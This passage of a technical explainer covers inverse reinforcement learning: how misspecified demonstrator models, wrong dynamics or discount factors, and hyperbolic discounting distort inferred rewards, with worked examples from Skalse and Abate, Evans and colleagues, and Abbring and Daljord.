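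Bou and colleagues start with a broad probability distribution over the weights and narrow it with each batch of pairs. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the distribution's volume, and report that it shrank from round to round. Training the original model on the average inferred reward then reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the classifier. The method treats each output as a single action with no later consequences, so changes in dynamics don't arise.

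The volume can shrink even if an important ambiguity remains, because the method approximates the distribution by treating the weights as independent. In the two-button environment, for example, the demonstrations determine only the sum 0.9θ + w, where θ is the weight on being in A and w is the weight on pressing button 1. With more data, the exact distribution narrows around the line where this sum is constant but stays equally wide along it. The approximation can't represent a distribution stretched along a slanted line, so with enough data it narrows in both directions and makes θ and w look almost certain.

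## How wrong a demonstrator model can be before the reward is wrong

Cautious and averaging agents both plan with the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. This set is guaranteed to contain the true reward only if the demonstrator model is right. If the true reward is excluded, more data only makes the observer more confident in the wrong rewards. No simple formula describes a human exactly, so in practice it matters how much error each model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined this tolerance and applied the definition to the three standard models.

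### A definition of robustness

Let f be the demonstrator model that the observer assumes, and g the process that really produces the behaviour. Both turn a reward function into a policy. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). The definition also needs a standard for when two rewards are equivalent, such as having the same optimal policies in a given environment, or ranking all policies there in the same order. The model f is then robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

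1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

The first condition is the guarantee itself: whatever the true reward is, every reward that the observer could settle on is equivalent to it.

The second condition rules out data that is impossible under the model. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator presses each button with positive probability, so no reward can explain a demonstrator who never presses button 2. The result then depends on how the algorithm handles such data. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing action as a very rare one, in which case this condition could be dropped.

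The third condition requires the model to work when it is correct. Without it, a model that confuses two very different rewards could pass by luck if the real demonstrator never produced the behaviour that the model predicts for both. The fourth only requires the model to be wrong.

This definition does not distinguish small errors in the reward from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore replaces "equivalent" in the first and third conditions with "at most ε apart", usually measured by the STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

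Under the exact version, a wrong model can never recover something that the demonstrator's real behaviour doesn't reveal. But under the approximate version, an observer with the wrong model can have a smaller guaranteed error than one with the right model, at best half as large.

### What each model tolerates

A lemma makes the exact version easy to apply. If a model works when it is correct, it tolerates a real demonstrator exactly when that demonstrator always acts as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. We can therefore find the errors a model tolerates by working out what behaviour it predicts for each reward equivalent to the true one.

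Suppose the observer only wants the right optimal policies and assumes that the demonstrator uses all the optimal actions and no others. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal actions, so this optimality model predicts the same behaviour for all of them and tolerates no deviation from it. If a demonstrator in the two-button environment presses button 2 once in a thousand times, the observer concludes that A and B are equally good, and an agent that plans with this reward can lose the full 0.9.

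The observer can be more wrong about the demonstrator when using the Boltzmann model. Two rewards with the same best actions can differ widely in how bad the other actions are, and the model predicts different error rates for them. Skalse and Abate prove that the model recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator gives every action some probability and gives the best action the highest. If several actions tie for best, they must also tie for most frequent. The observer can be quite wrong about how often the demonstrator errs, as long as these conditions hold.

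For example, suppose a demonstrator picks the better button 90% of the time however much is at stake. In the version of the environment with a trap, where button 1 in A gives 1 and button 2 gives −10, the true loss from pressing button 2 is 0.9 in Start and 11 in A. A Boltzmann observer with T = 1 infers a loss of log 9 ≈ 2.2 in both states, because the log-odds of the demonstrator's choices are the same in both. The learned reward still has the right best policy. But under it, going to B loses 2.2, which is more than the 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 lost by going to A and pressing button 2 there. The true losses are 0.9 and 9.9.

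Recovering the full ranking of policies is therefore harder. Of the reward changes that preserve this ranking, only scaling affects a Boltzmann-rational policy, and it has the same effect as changing the temperature. So the Boltzmann model recovers the full ranking only if nothing but its temperature is wrong. The same argument applies to the soft-optimal model, where the temperature is the weight on the entropy bonus.

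The real temperature may depend on the demonstrator's reward function, but it has to be the same in every state. The 90% demonstrator doesn't meet this condition because it acts as if its temperature were 0.41 in Start and 5 in A.

| Assumed model | Recovers the optimal policies if | Recovers the full ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never, except in the smallest environments |
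| Boltzmann-rational | The best action is always the most frequent | Only the temperature is wrong |
| Soft-optimal | No simple condition known | Only the entropy weight is wrong |

A soft-optimal demonstrator can violate the condition on the most frequent action, which is why the Boltzmann observer in the earlier trap example ranked A below B. The reverse mistake is also possible. If button 1 in A gives −0.5, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes to A 39% of the time. An observer who assumes soft-optimality expects the demonstrator to avoid A because of the trap. Since 39% is higher than it expects, the observer concludes that A is worth 0.19 more than B. An agent that acts on this conclusion loses 0.45.

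In the approximate version with ε below 0.5, both noisy models tolerate demonstrators who act as the model predicts for a slightly wrong reward. If we set aside shaping, redistribution and scale, the reward can change by up to sin(2 arcsin ε) of its remaining size, or about 20% for ε = 0.1.

All these guarantees concern the source environment. Under other dynamics, all three models fail the third condition.

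### When a wrong temperature does harm

Suppose the demonstrator's temperature is 2 but the observer assumes 1. With a reward of 1 for being in A, the log-odds of pressing button 1 in Start are 0.9/2 = 0.45, so the observer infers a reward of 0.5. This halves every return but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an agent that maximises the learned reward still presses button 1 every time.

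The scale of the learned reward matters when the agent weighs that reward against something else, as a soft-optimal agent does with entropy. For such agents, the transfer guarantees of Villin and colleagues include an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality when the temperature is wrong.

In the two-button environment, suppose the demonstrator's temperature is 0.5, while the observer and the agent both use 1. The observer infers a reward of 2 for being in A, and the agent presses button 1 with probability 0.86 instead of 0.71. This policy loses 0.06, measured by the true reward plus the entropy bonus at T = 1. The loss comes from the demonstrator, whose policy loses the same 0.06 by that measure, so more demonstrations would not reduce it.

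A known penalty causes a similar problem. Suppose a penalty of 0.5 for pressing button 1 is added to the example where the demonstrator has a temperature of 2. Going to A is still worthwhile, at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Under the learned reward, it is worth 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the agent presses button 2 and loses 0.4.

Combining demonstrations from several environments also requires the temperature error to be the same in all of them. Suppose the temperature is 1 with the original wiring but 2 with the wires crossed, perhaps because the crossed wiring confuses the demonstrator. An observer who assumes 1 throughout gets the equations d + 0.9D = 0.9 and d − 0.9D = −0.45, where d is the extra reward for pressing button 1 and D is how much more A is worth than B. Solving them gives d = 0.225 and D = 0.75, so the observer infers a liking for button 1 that the demonstrator doesn't have. In an environment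 where button 1 leads to A 40% of the time and button 2 leads to A 60% of the time, an agent with this reward presses button 1 and loses 0.18. The wrong temperature would have been harmless in each source environment taken separately.

### Wrong assumptions about the dynamics

The observer can also be wrong about where actions lead, or about where the demonstrator believes they lead. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed and actual dynamics differ at all, none of the three standard models is robust, whichever environment we use to compare the optimal policies. The result holds for any model that successor redistribution leaves unchanged. A similar theorem holds for a wrong discount factor.

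The proof builds on the failure of rewards to transfer between dynamics. P₁ denotes the dynamics the observer assumes, P₂ the dynamics behind the demonstrator's behaviour, and P₃ the dynamics used to compare the rewards. Since P₁ and P₂ differ, P₃ can't equal both.

- If P₃ differs from P₁, the assumed model gives the same behaviour for some pairs of rewards that have different optimal policies under P₃. This violates the third condition.
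- If P₃ differs from P₂, some pairs of true rewards produce the same real behaviour but have different optimal policies under P₃. The observer sees the same data in both cases and can't be right about both.

Requiring the learned reward to be only approximately correct does not solve the problem. The pairs of rewards in the proof can be almost 1 apart in STARC distance, so no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, however small the error in the dynamics. The observer therefore loses even the guarantee that a noisy model gives in the source environment.

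A particular learner may do much better than this worst case. Suppose button 1 leads to A 79% of the time, the observer believes it does so 80% of the time, and button 2 always leads to B. The log-odds of pressing button 1 are 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.711. An observer who considers only rewards for being in A infers a reward of 0.711/(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.99 instead of 1, which does no harm. The theorem's failures come from contrived rewards, such as the earlier additions of 20 and −80, which average zero only under the assumed dynamics.

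This theorem may also fail if rewards are restricted to state-action pairs, but Skalse and Abate argue that the restriction changes little overall. For the Boltzmann model to recover the full ranking, the error in the dynamics would still have to affect the demonstrator's policy exactly as a change in temperature would. The example meets this condition because it has only one real choice. With several choices, a small error in the dynamics will usually affect them in different proportions.

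The theorem also compares only reward functions, not the behavior they lead to. Suppose the wires are crossed and the demonstrator knows it, but the observer believes in the original wiring. The demonstrator presses button 2 with probability 0.71, and the observer concludes that B is worth 1 more than A. An agent that shares the observer's belief presses button 2 to reach B, but arrives in A and earns 0.9. If someone then corrects its belief about the wiring, the agent presses button 1 and ends up in B.

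This cancellation occurs for any Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. In each state, the demonstrator most often takes the action that is best in reality, and the learned reward makes that same action best under the assumed dynamics. Correcting the dynamics without inferring the reward again can therefore make the agent perform worse.

### Small changes in behaviour

A demonstrator model might be wrong in some unknown way but still predict almost the right policy for every reward. Skalse and Abate call the real process a δ-perturbation of the model if, for every reward, the policies they produce are at most δ apart. Sampling error also makes the observed policy differ slightly from the one the model predicts.

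They prove that the error in the learned reward stays within ε under every such perturbation if and only if the model assigns policies more than δ apart to any two rewards more than ε apart. If the model does this, the learned reward must be within ε of the true one, because the model's policies for the two are within δ of each other. If it doesn't, some two rewards more than ε apart have policies within δ of each other. A demonstrator who follows the model but swaps these two policies is a δ-perturbation, and when the demonstrator has one of these rewards, the observer infers the other.

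No continuous model has this property when the STARC distance measures the error in the reward, for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1. Any reward that distinguishes between policies ranks them in the opposite order from its negative, so the distance between the two rewards is 1, and shrinking both towards zero doesn't change this. But as they shrink, their policies both approach the policy for a reward of zero everywhere. In the two-button environment with T = 1, a demonstrator with a reward of 0.01 for being in A presses button 1 50.2% of the time, and one with a reward of −0.01 presses it 49.8% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two rewards.

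However, this demonstrator has only a weak preference about where it goes, and an agent that learns the opposite reward loses only 0.009. The STARC distance is still at its maximum because it doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such small rewards are unlikely in practice and consider setting a minimum size. They prove that a minimum size for the whole reward function doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without changing behaviour. For example, adding 1 to every reward turns 0.01 and −0.01 in A into 1.01 and 0.99, with 1 everywhere else. Both reward functions are now large, but the demonstrator's choices are still almost random.

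Setting a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects choices works better. If the values of A and B must differ by at least 1, the demonstrator presses button 1 at least 71% or at most 29% of the time. An error of 20 percentage points then can't make the observer wrong about which is worth more.

In larger environments, the reward also needs a maximum size. If the rewards in the trap example are ten times larger, button 1 in A gives 10. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator then avoids button 2 in A more than 99% of the time whether it gives −100 or 5, so the two policies are less than one percentage point apart. But going to A and pressing button 2 is far worse than going to B if button 2 gives −100, and better than going to B if it gives 5.

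With both limits in place, the negative result no longer holds for the noisy models. Once we remove shaping and redistribution, the remaining rewards form a closed and bounded set in which different rewards always have different policies. The policies of any two rewards at least ε apart therefore differ by at least some positive amount that depends only on ε. So for every ε there is some δ, possibly very small, such that the learned reward is off by less than ε whenever the demonstrator model's policy is off by less than δ.

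Measuring the loss in units of reward, and not as a share of what was at stake, gives a guarantee without any limits on size. Suppose the demonstrator is close to Boltzmann-rational, and the observed log-odds between any two actions are within e of what the model predicts for the true reward. An agent that maximises the learned reward takes the most frequent action in each state. That action can be worse than the best one by at most Te, since a larger gap would have shown up in the log-odds. Adding up these losses over time gives

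regret ≤ Te/(1 − γ)

in the source environment. If T = 1, γ = 0.9 and e = 0.02, regret is at most 0.2. Small errors in predicted behaviour therefore cause proportionally small losses, although 0.2 may be everything that a nearly indifferent demonstrator had to gain.

### A linear bound and its assumptions

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2023) shows that small adversarial biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But it also proves that if the demonstrator model is strongly log-concave, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model. The paper reports support for the theory from discrete and continuous control tasks, with both simulated and human data.

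Strong log-concavity means that the fit to the data falls off at least as fast as a quadratic curve on either side of the best-fitting reward. Write L(θ) for the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the demonstrator's actions when the reward weights are θ. Let θ̂ be the best-fitting weights, θ* the true ones, and c the smallest curvature of L. Then

(c/2) × ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≤ K

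where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed behaviour from the real behaviour at the true reward, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts data. The first inequality is strong log-concavity. The second holds because no model can predict the demonstrator's actions better on average than the demonstrator's own probabilities do. The squared error in the weights is therefore at most 2K/c, which is linear in K.

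In the two-button environment, suppose the only weight is the reward for being in A, which lies between −2 and 2 and has a true value of 1. The curvature is then at least 0.099. If the demonstrator presses button 1 with probability 0.69 instead of the predicted 0.71, K is about 0.001, and the bound limits the error in the weight to 0.15. The actual error is 0.11.

Skalse and Abate make three objections. The first is that ordinary distance between rewards is a poor measure of error. The trap example supports this. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator presses button 2 in A about once in 60,000 times. If the real demonstrator presses it only once in a billion times, the observer infers a reward of about −20 instead of −10. Even rarer presses would make the error arbitrarily large, but the best policy never changes.

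If the learned reward is within Δ of the true one everywhere, each policy's return under the two rewards differs by at most Δ/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) under any dynamics. A small STARC distance in the source environment does not guarantee low regret in other environments.

The second objection is that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, but most problems don't have one. If we add a second weight for pressing button 1 in Start, the fit has a flat direction, so c = 0 and the bound gives no limit. The assumption therefore excludes the ambiguity that makes transfer fail.

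Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity opaque and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. A partial answer is that, for soft-optimal demonstrators with bounded feature weights, the linear bound applies to the part of the reward that the data can identify. The bound may still be loose, because c is tiny when the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes.

Demonstrations with the wires crossed add the missing curvature, so the bound covers both weights. But the demonstrator model then has to be nearly right in both environments. If the demonstrator hasn't noticed that the wires are crossed, K is 0.38 in that environment, hundreds of times larger than in the 69% example.

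## Wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator discounts the future

To infer a reward, the observer needs to know the dynamics and the demonstrator's temperature and discount factor. It usually has to guess the discount factor, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward. A separate problem arises when the guess is right but the agent in the target environment plans with a different discount factor, perhaps because an engineer wants a robot to give future rewards more weight than the person who taught it did.

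### Assuming the wrong factor

A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 8.1 now and a reward of 10 two steps later, because 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.5 and a later reward of 10 can fit the same demonstrations exactly by inferring an immediate reward of 0.5² × 10 = 2.5.

The mistake does harm once the delay changes. Suppose an agent with the learned rewards can have either the small prize for certain or an even chance of the large one, both now. It values the small prize at 2.5 and the gamble at 5, so it gambles. The small prize is actually worth 8.1 and the gamble 5, so the agent loses 3.1 in true expected reward. The agent also gambles if the observer sets the scale by the small prize, because fixing that prize at 8.1 leads the observer to infer 32.4 for the large one.

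Correcting the discount factor after inferring the rewards can make the agent's choice worse, as in the crossed-wires example. If the large prize comes after three steps instead of two, it is worth only 7.29 to the demonstrator, who takes the small one. An agent that keeps both the learned rewards and the wrong factor also takes the small prize, because it values the small prize at 2.5 and the large one at 1.25. If its factor is reset to 0.9, it values the large prize at 7.29 and the small one still at 2.5, so it waits and loses 0.81.

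The distortion grows with the delay. Over n steps, the observer gets the ratio of the two rewards wrong by a factor of (assumed factor / true factor)ⁿ. Assuming a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.9 makes the early prize look 11% less valuable when the delay is two steps, but 68% less valuable when it is 20 steps. If every consequence comes after the same delay, the wrong factor changes only the scale of the inferred reward. In the two-button environment, an observer who assumes 0.5 and considers only rewards for being in A infers a reward of 1.8 instead of 1, and an agent that maximises this reward still goes to A.

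### Planning with a different factor

The second problem doesn't require any mistake about the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with three states, where the agent can go from the first to the last either directly or through an optional middle state. Suppose the demonstrator's factor is 0.95, the observer knows this, and the learned reward differs from the true one by a potential of 100 on the middle state. This adds 95 for entering the middle state and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. At 0.95 the two cancel:

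95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0

At 0.90 they don't:

95 − 0.90 × 100 = 5

The detour now looks 5 better than it is, so an agent takes it even if its true value is −1. With a potential of −100, the detour looks 5 worse than it is, so the agent avoids it even if its true value is 1. Both rewards fit the demonstrations as well as the true reward does.

The same thing happens in any environment. Write γ₁ for the source factor and γ₂ for the target factor. Shaping with the first equals shaping with the second plus a remainder:

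γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracket is harmless in the target. The remainder acts as a hidden reward for arriving in s′, and the demonstrations provide no information about it because they provide none about Φ. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough potential makes this hidden reward outweigh everything else.

Skalse and Abate prove four theorems about the two problems. The theorems cover every demonstrator model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including the three standard ones. Their only condition on the dynamics is that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

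| Theorem | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | The target's factor differs from the source's | Some rewards that fit the same behaviour have different optimal policies in the target |
| 55 | The same | Such rewards can be at a STARC distance of 1 in the target, or arbitrarily close to it |
| 63 | The observer assumes the wrong factor | The model isn't robust, whichever factor the comparison of optimal policies uses |
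| 74 | The same | No guarantee on the STARC distance below 0.5 is possible |

"Robust" is defined by the four conditions in the previous section. The last two theorems follow from the first two by the same argument as for wrong dynamics. The discount factor used for the comparison can't equal both the assumed factor and the real one. Skalse and Abate find the results surprising, because programmers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell afterwards which factor a policy was based on.

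### How large the damage can be

Like those about dynamics, these theorems describe a worst case and ignore the size of the rewards. In the three-state example, the potential must exceed 20 before the agent takes a detour that loses 1 unit of reward. If the discount factor changes only from 0.95 to 0.94, the potential must exceed 100. An observer who knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1 can rule out a potential above 2 on the middle state, since the reward for leaving that state changes by the whole potential. The error in the value of the detour is then at most 0.1.

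For a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal demonstrator, the remainder also gives a general limit. Added up over time, it can favour one policy over another by no more than the following amount, so an agent that maximises the learned reward has

regret ≤ |γ₁ − γ₂| × (largest potential − smallest potential)/(1 − γ₂)

Doubling the potential doubles this limit, and so does halving the gap between γ₁ and γ₂ while making the potential four times larger.

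A small potential can cause a larger error than a large one if its effects last. Suppose the potential is 20 on a state that the agent never leaves. Shaping then adds 19 on arrival and subtracts 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted subtractions total 19 and exactly cancel the addition. At 0.90 they total only 9, so entering the state looks 10 better than it is. This error is twice the one from the potential of 100 on the middle state, and it equals the limit in the formula.

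Restricting the form of the reward helps with the ambiguity from shaping but not with the error from a wrong discount factor. If the observer of the two prizes knows that only the prizes carry reward, it can rule out shaping. With the right factor of 0.9, it then infers the correct ratio of 8.1 to 10, which an agent can use with any discount factor. With the wrong factor, it still infers 2.5 to 10.

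### When behaviour reveals the discount factor

The demonstrations generally don't reveal the discount factor, so observers can't use them to avoid the first error. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from results of Rust (1994) and of Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the reward of one anchor action is fixed at zero in every state, then for any discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, exactly one reward function explains the choices perfectly. The two prizes are a small example, where 8.1 goes with a discount factor of 0.9 and 2.5 with a factor of 0.5.

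Economists usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that this often lacks an economic justification, because estimates of people's discount factors vary widely between populations and kinds of choice.

The alternative is to assume an exclusion restriction, which means that some circumstance changes the demonstrator's prospects but not its immediate reward. For example, a new regulation might raise a household's future heating costs without changing what a new boiler costs today. Similarly, someone deciding whether to buy a games console may expect better games next year. The more strongly a demonstrator reacts to such prospects, the more patient it is.

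Here is a case where this works. A customer with T = 1 can enter a shop or go home, and entering has an unknown cost that is the same for two shops. One step later the customer either buys something or leaves, leaving gives 0, and the task ends. In the first shop, the customer buys 88% of the time, so buying there is worth log(0.88/0.12) = 2. In the second, the customer buys half the time, so buying is worth 0. Including the entropy bonus, being inside is worth log(1 + e²) = 2.13 in the first shop and log 2 = 0.69 in the second, a difference of 1.43. If the log-odds of entering are 1.29 higher for the first shop, the discount factor is

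1.29/1.43 = 0.9

The unknown cost of entering cancels out. The method is this simple because the customer's last choice doesn't affect any future rewards, so the observer can learn the rewards for that choice without knowing the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord trace this argument to a study of mobile phone plans by Yao and co-authors.

With more steps to come, one exclusion restriction may leave several candidates. Suppose some news raises what the demonstrator can gain at the next step by 4 and lowers what it can gain at the step after by 4. The log-odds then change by

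4γ − 4γ²

which is 0.36 for γ = 0.9 and also for γ = 0.1. A patient demonstrator hardly minds when the gain arrives, and an impatient one hardly minds about either step, so both react weakly and for opposite reasons.

Abbring and Daljord prove that, in general, an exclusion restriction narrows the possible discount factors to a finite set, leaving out values very close to 1, but the set may have more than one member. Applied studies have often assumed that it has only one. That is true in some classes of problem, including decisions about when to stop and decisions to replace a worn-out machine and start afresh. A second exclusion restriction adds a second equation that the true discount factor must also solve. The restrictions can also be shown to be false, because some patterns of choice contradict them, whereas the unrestricted model fits any choices.

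These results all require the observer to know the distribution of the random part of the choices. The exponential choice rule corresponds to one such distribution, and the results extend to any other known, continuous one. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if the observer assumes almost nothing about the random part, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data, even in models where the reward has a known form. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors can identify a reward, but their theorem doesn't solve this problem because the observer has to know both factors beforehand.

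### Discounting that changes with time

Even the right discount factor would not describe most people well, because no single factor does. With exponential discounting, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by the same number, so the ranking of two future rewards never changes as they come closer. Human rankings do change. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an agent that takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, it changes its mind. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal by giving a reward at delay d the weight

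1/(1 + kd)

where k sets the degree of impatience. With k = 1, a delay of one day halves the value of a reward that is due now but takes only 3% off one that is 30 days away.

An agent whose preferences will change needs some way of dealing with its future self. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym example to distinguish three kinds of planner. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that gives 30. Going home gives 0 at any point. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent prefers going home, which is worth 0.

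| Planner | How it treats its future self | At the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the plan that was best at the start | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naive | Expects to follow today's plan, then makes a new one | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its own change of mind | Goes home without buying |

The three planners coincide under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate cite Strotz's result that only exponential discounting is consistent over time.

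An observer who assumes exponential discounting misreads both naive and sophisticated customers. A naive customer pays for a gym membership and never uses it. If going home is worth 0, an optimal exponential discounter would do this only if buying the membership weren't unpleasant, so the observer concludes that the customer doesn't mind paying. A sophisticated customer never buys a membership. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the gym isn't worth the trouble, although under the true rewards, buying a membership and using it is worth 8.9 at that factor.

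### The way past the donut store

Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for such planners. It computes the expected utility of an action with a counter d for the delay from the present:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

The agent sets the counter d to 0 and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(αEU), where α plays the role of 1/T. The two types in the model differ only in how they predict their next action a′. The naive agent uses d + 1, as if its future self would still discount from today, while the sophisticated agent uses 0, the value its future self will actually use.

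Their example is a walk to lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the store. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, which makes donuts tempting.

An example with one store and invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. The donut gives 10 on arrival and −6 a step later. The cafe gives nothing on arrival and 12 a step later. The store is four steps away, the cafe is two steps beyond the store, and k = 1.

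| | Value of the donut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 10/5 − 6/6 = 1 | 12/8 = 1.5 |
| At the door of the store | 10 − 6/2 = 7 | 12/4 = 3 |

Alice sets out for the cafe but gives in at the door of the store. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so the short route is worth only 1 to her. She takes a route that is two steps longer but avoids the store, because it is worth 12/10 = 1.2.

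Evans and colleagues' program uses walks like these to infer the utilities, k, the noise, the type of planner and the agent's beliefs together. It starts from uniform distributions over all of them. Another branch of the donut store was closer to Alice's starting point, and she would have gone there if she had simply wanted a donut. The program therefore infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donut on the way.

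In a harder test, the agent ate at the donut chain in two episodes and at the cafe in one. The program assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the cafe. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. The 120 subjects who knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it favour the cafe before rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's walk and Beth's. Subjects without that background more often explained the walks by false beliefs or a plain preference. For example, Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. The program also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, because temptation produces the walks only for a narrow range of utilities. Of the 50 subjects who saw the three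 episodes, 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the cafe, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split.

In the experiments, the program's inferences about a stranger's lunch choices somewhat resembled people's. This doesn't show that the program or the people were right about the stranger's preferences, because there was no real agent whose preferences anyone could check. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

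### What a hyperbolic demonstrator leaves open

Skalse and Abate ask what the behaviour reveals when the observer does know the type of planner and the value of k. They use noisy versions of the three planners, which choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. They consider only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) add up to infinity in a task that never ends.

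For naive and sophisticated planners, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if their action-values in each state differ by the same amount for every action, so the ambiguity is again one free number per state. With exponential discounting, a short formula converts one such reward into the other. With non-exponential discounting, there is no such formula, and the observer has to work backwards from the end of the task. The resolute planner is a harder case. Its behaviour in a state can depend on when it gets there, and Skalse and Abate leave open exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour.

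The free numbers do damage when someone learns a reward from an impatient person and then plans without the impatience, which is a natural thing to want from an assistant. At the gym, compare the true reward with one that gives 1 for buying the membership, −2 for exercising and 2 for the benefits. To a naive planner with k = 1, buying is worth 1 at the start under both, and exercising is worth −1 after the purchase under both:

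−16 + 30/2 = −1

−2 + 2/2 = −1

The naive customer therefore behaves identically under the two rewards, at any temperature, but an exponential planner with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves differently. Under the true reward, exercising after the purchase is worth −16 + 27 = 11. Under the other reward, it is worth −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, so the agent buys the membership and goes home, for a true return of −1 instead of 8.9. The observer modeled the customer's planning correctly but still couldn't tell whether the customer wants to be fit or merely likes joining gyms.

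Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is nearly universal. In any task of this kind where some action affects the chance of reaching some later state before the end, every true reward has a counterpart that fits the demonstrations equally well but leads the new planner to behave differently, unless the demonstrator and the new planner give the same weight to a delay of one step. For k = 1, the demonstrator's weight is 1/2, so the only exponential planner exempt from this result is the one with a discount factor of exactly 0.5. But that planner gives a two-step delay a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/3, and a second theorem shows that any such difference within the length of the task leads to the same problem under some dynamics.

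### Measuring present bias

Economists often replace the hyperbola with a simpler two-parameter curve. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, between 0 and 1, is an extra penalty on everything delayed. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) examines whether both parameters can be identified from the choices of a sophisticated agent.

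Without further assumptions, every pair of β and δ fits the data with some reward function. Two exclusion restrictions reduce these to a finite number of pairs, with an upper limit that depends on the length of the task or the number of states. In practice, the data determine the product βδ well but β and δ separately much less well. Abbring and colleagues found this even in simulations of a three-period model where only one pair would fit unlimited data.

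The reason is that β and δ are nearly interchangeable in the equations. A choice between now and later depends on the product βδ, and the exclusion restrictions mostly use such choices. They barely capture the change of mind that distinguishes present bias. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for people who give up future options without any immediate gain, such as savers who lock their money away. Beth's detour is another example of this behaviour.

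The analysis does not readily extend to naive agents, because the observer also needs to know what these agents believe about their own future bias. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) likewise assumes that this belief is correct. Fang and Wang published a proof for partly naive agents in 2015, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that it was wrong. Mahajan and co-authors have a result for such agents in a three-period model with particular exclusion restrictions.

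### A deliberately short horizon

A discount factor below the true one can help when there are few demonstrations, even though a wrong factor only did harm in the cases so far. For a discount factor γ, 1/(1 − γ) is often called the effective horizon, because rewards much further away than that hardly count. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 2 steps for γ = 0.5.

The reason is overfitting. A longer horizon lets the learner produce more complex policies by varying the reward, and a learner with a rich set of policies and little data ends up fitting accidents of the sample. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still has 12% of its weight, so it can help to fit a chance quirk in the demonstrations. With a factor of 0.5, it has about a millionth of its weight, which is too little to help.

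The drawback of a short horizon is the error in the two-prize example, which no amount of data removes. The best horizon should therefore get longer as demonstrations accumulate. The learner can choose it by cross-validation, fitting a reward for each candidate horizon on part of the data and keeping the horizon and reward that best predict the rest.

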